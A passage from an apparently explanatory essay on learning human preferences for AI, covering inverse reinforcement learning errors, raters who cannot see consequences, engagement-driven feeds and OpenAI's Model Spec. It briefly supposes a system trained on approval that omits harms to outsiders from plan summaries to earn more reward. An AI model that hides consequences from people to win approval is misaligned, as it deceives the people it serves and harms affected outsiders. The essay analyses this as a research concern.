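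The 2022 analysis counts an inferred goal as either equivalent to the true one or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is. Their measure is zero when two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically, so doubling every number in a reward doesn't count as an error, because the person's preferences stay the same. They call a model of how people choose robust, within some margin, if an algorithm that relies on it can never miss the true goal by more than that margin. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal.

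This worst-case result shows that some goals would come out badly wrong, not that a typical person's would. Knowing something about the goal beforehand can also rule out some of the bad cases. For example, someone who already knows that Nadia cares about both payoffs, and only wants to know how much, can go wrong in far fewer ways than an algorithm that considers every possible reward. But even with that knowledge, the dictators' weight came out anywhere from 0.12 to 0.51.

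### Raters who don't see the consequences

Companies often train chatbots on people's judgements instead of their actions. They show a person two answers, ask which is better, and use many such comparisons to estimate a reward, usually with the same logistic formula. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that earn a high reward. This works as intended only if the person can tell what each answer would lead to.

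Suppose raters compare pairs of plans that an AI system has written for a client. Plan A earns the client $6 and plan B earns $5. As in the hidden-information game, one plan also gives an outsider $5 and the other gives $1, but the raters can't see which. If α is 1 per dollar, they will pick plan A 73 percent of the time, however much they care about outsiders.

If the developers wrongly assume that the raters knew the effects, they will estimate a, the weight on the outsider, from the same formulas as before. When plan A hurts the outsider, plan B is worth 4a − 1 more than plan A, and raters choose as if this were −1. When plan A helps the outsider, plan A is worth 4a + 1 more than plan B, and raters choose as if this were 1. Both cases give an estimate of zero for a. The developers' model would fit the data perfectly, so they would have no sign that they had trained a system to ignore outsiders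 even though the raters might care about outsiders a lot.

These raters had no way to look, so they haven't avoided information. In practice, raters might be able to check by running a program or reading a long document, but someone who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason not to. More than half of the participants in one of Exley and Kessler's studies passed up a free click that would have earned them more money, so raters probably don't always make the effort for somebody else's benefit. But those participants were playing a small game for themselves, and professional raters may be more careful.

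A developer could fix the error in the example by showing raters the consequences before asking for a judgement, but this might introduce another error. Raters who know that their employer will read their answers may judge more generously than they would choose in private, as people did in front of the committee in Bonn.

Training on approval could also encourage an AI system to keep people ignorant. If raters approve of a plan more often when its summary leaves out the harm to an outsider, the system earns more reward by leaving it out. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining an agent as manipulating or overriding someone's preferences when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. This definition works well for a client who would want to know about the harm, but if the client would rather not know, an observer first has to decide what the client's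 standards are.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have the largest collections of everyday choices, and use these choices to decide what to show people next. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports an audit of Twitter, whose ranking algorithm relied on engagement, such as likes, replies and shares. The researchers compared the posts the algorithm selected for each user with the most recent posts from accounts the user followed, and asked the users about both.

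The algorithm's selection contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. So at least for politics, a system that learned from what people engaged with did not give them what they said they wanted.

This doesn't prove that the stated preference is the real one. A person who replies to an infuriating post and says they would rather not have seen it may be like Alice with the doughnuts, or they may enjoy the argument and not like to admit it.

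The researchers also looked at what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated preferences. There would be less anger and hostility, but users might see fewer posts from people they disagree with, which suggests a problem with asking people what they want to see. The study was not about wilful ignorance, but a person could easily tell a ranking system that they don't want to see posts about factory farming. The system would then hide those posts, so the person would no longer have to avoid the information themselves.

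Engagement data could have the same effect without anyone asking for it. If someone always scrolls past posts about pigs, an algorithm will probably treat this as lack of interest and show fewer of them. Yet the German students who preferred not to watch the pig film responded particularly strongly when they did see it. Scrolling alone doesn't show whether a person is indifferent to a subject or cares enough to find it painful.

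### Should preferences be the target at all?

If the evidence about people's preferences is this unreliable, one response is to aim AI systems at something other than preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises several related views, including the view that an AI system should satisfy, as far as possible, the preferences of the person it serves or the combined preferences of many people. The paper proposes that AI systems instead follow standards appropriate to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

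For instance, people might agree that an assistant handling money should mention any serious harm to others before it acts. The assistant could then follow that rule without estimating how much Nadia values a stranger's dollar or deciding which of her choices was sincere. But some of the difficulty would move to the negotiation over the rules, because people who like having an excuse may favour rules that leave them one, such as requiring assistants to mention harm only when someone asks.

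*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives another reason not to use preferences as a target. It argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with an AI system, and that these preferences exist at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments. If a system satisfies every wish people express, their satisfaction alone can't show whether it respected them or influenced what they came to want. For example, a ranking system that gradually hides an upsetting subject could leave its users perfectly satisfied with a view of the world it helped create.

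Defenders of preference learning have several good replies. They never had to take every choice at face value, and Evans and colleagues show that an algorithm can infer a preference that somebody acts against most of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair", because there are many possible assumptions between full rationality and none at all. The critics also need evidence about what people care about to judge whether a negotiated standard is any good. And a system that ignored what people want in favour of a standard could easily become paternalistic.

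These replies work best when the person would welcome the correction. If Nadia overlooked the button, she would probably be glad if an assistant pointed it out. If she left it alone on purpose, an assistant that acts on her informed preference overrides her wish, and one that respects her wish helps her avoid knowing about the stranger. With better inference, the assistant could tell whether she left the button alone on purpose, but it would still have to decide what to do.

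OpenAI's current guidance for its models falls between these views. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a revision of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under this guidance, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is. They should also understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

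People can say what they want directly in instructions, which avoids some of the problems of inferring values from behaviour. But they can also give instructions that leave what they want unsaid, as many did when they turned a dial towards profit and let a machine cheat for them.

The document partly addresses people who haven't thought about the consequences. A passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. One example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision. An assistant that followed this guidance could tell Nadia that the stranger's payoffs were available, and would then let her choose.

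Other parts of the guidance limit what a model should infer. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers can use priorities they have mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but that a model shouldn't give them one just because it thinks they want to hear it. Someone who always avoids unwelcome facts would therefore have to ask for a one-sided answer. The dictators in Grossman's experiment rarely chose ignorance when they had to click to remain ignorant.

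The guidance does less for people who want to bind themselves. Mowshowitz describes a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a cake. The model should check first, but order the cake if the user says to ignore the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to make such rules harder to override. The same question would arise if Nadia told an assistant always to show her how her choices affect other people, and then told it not to when $6 was on the screen.

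OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. But the document also gives a model reasons, independent of Nadia's values, to consider the stranger. Newsroom America reports that models following it should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the circumstances of the people affected. An assistant that does this can give weight to the stranger's four dollars without first finding out how much Nadia cares about the stranger.
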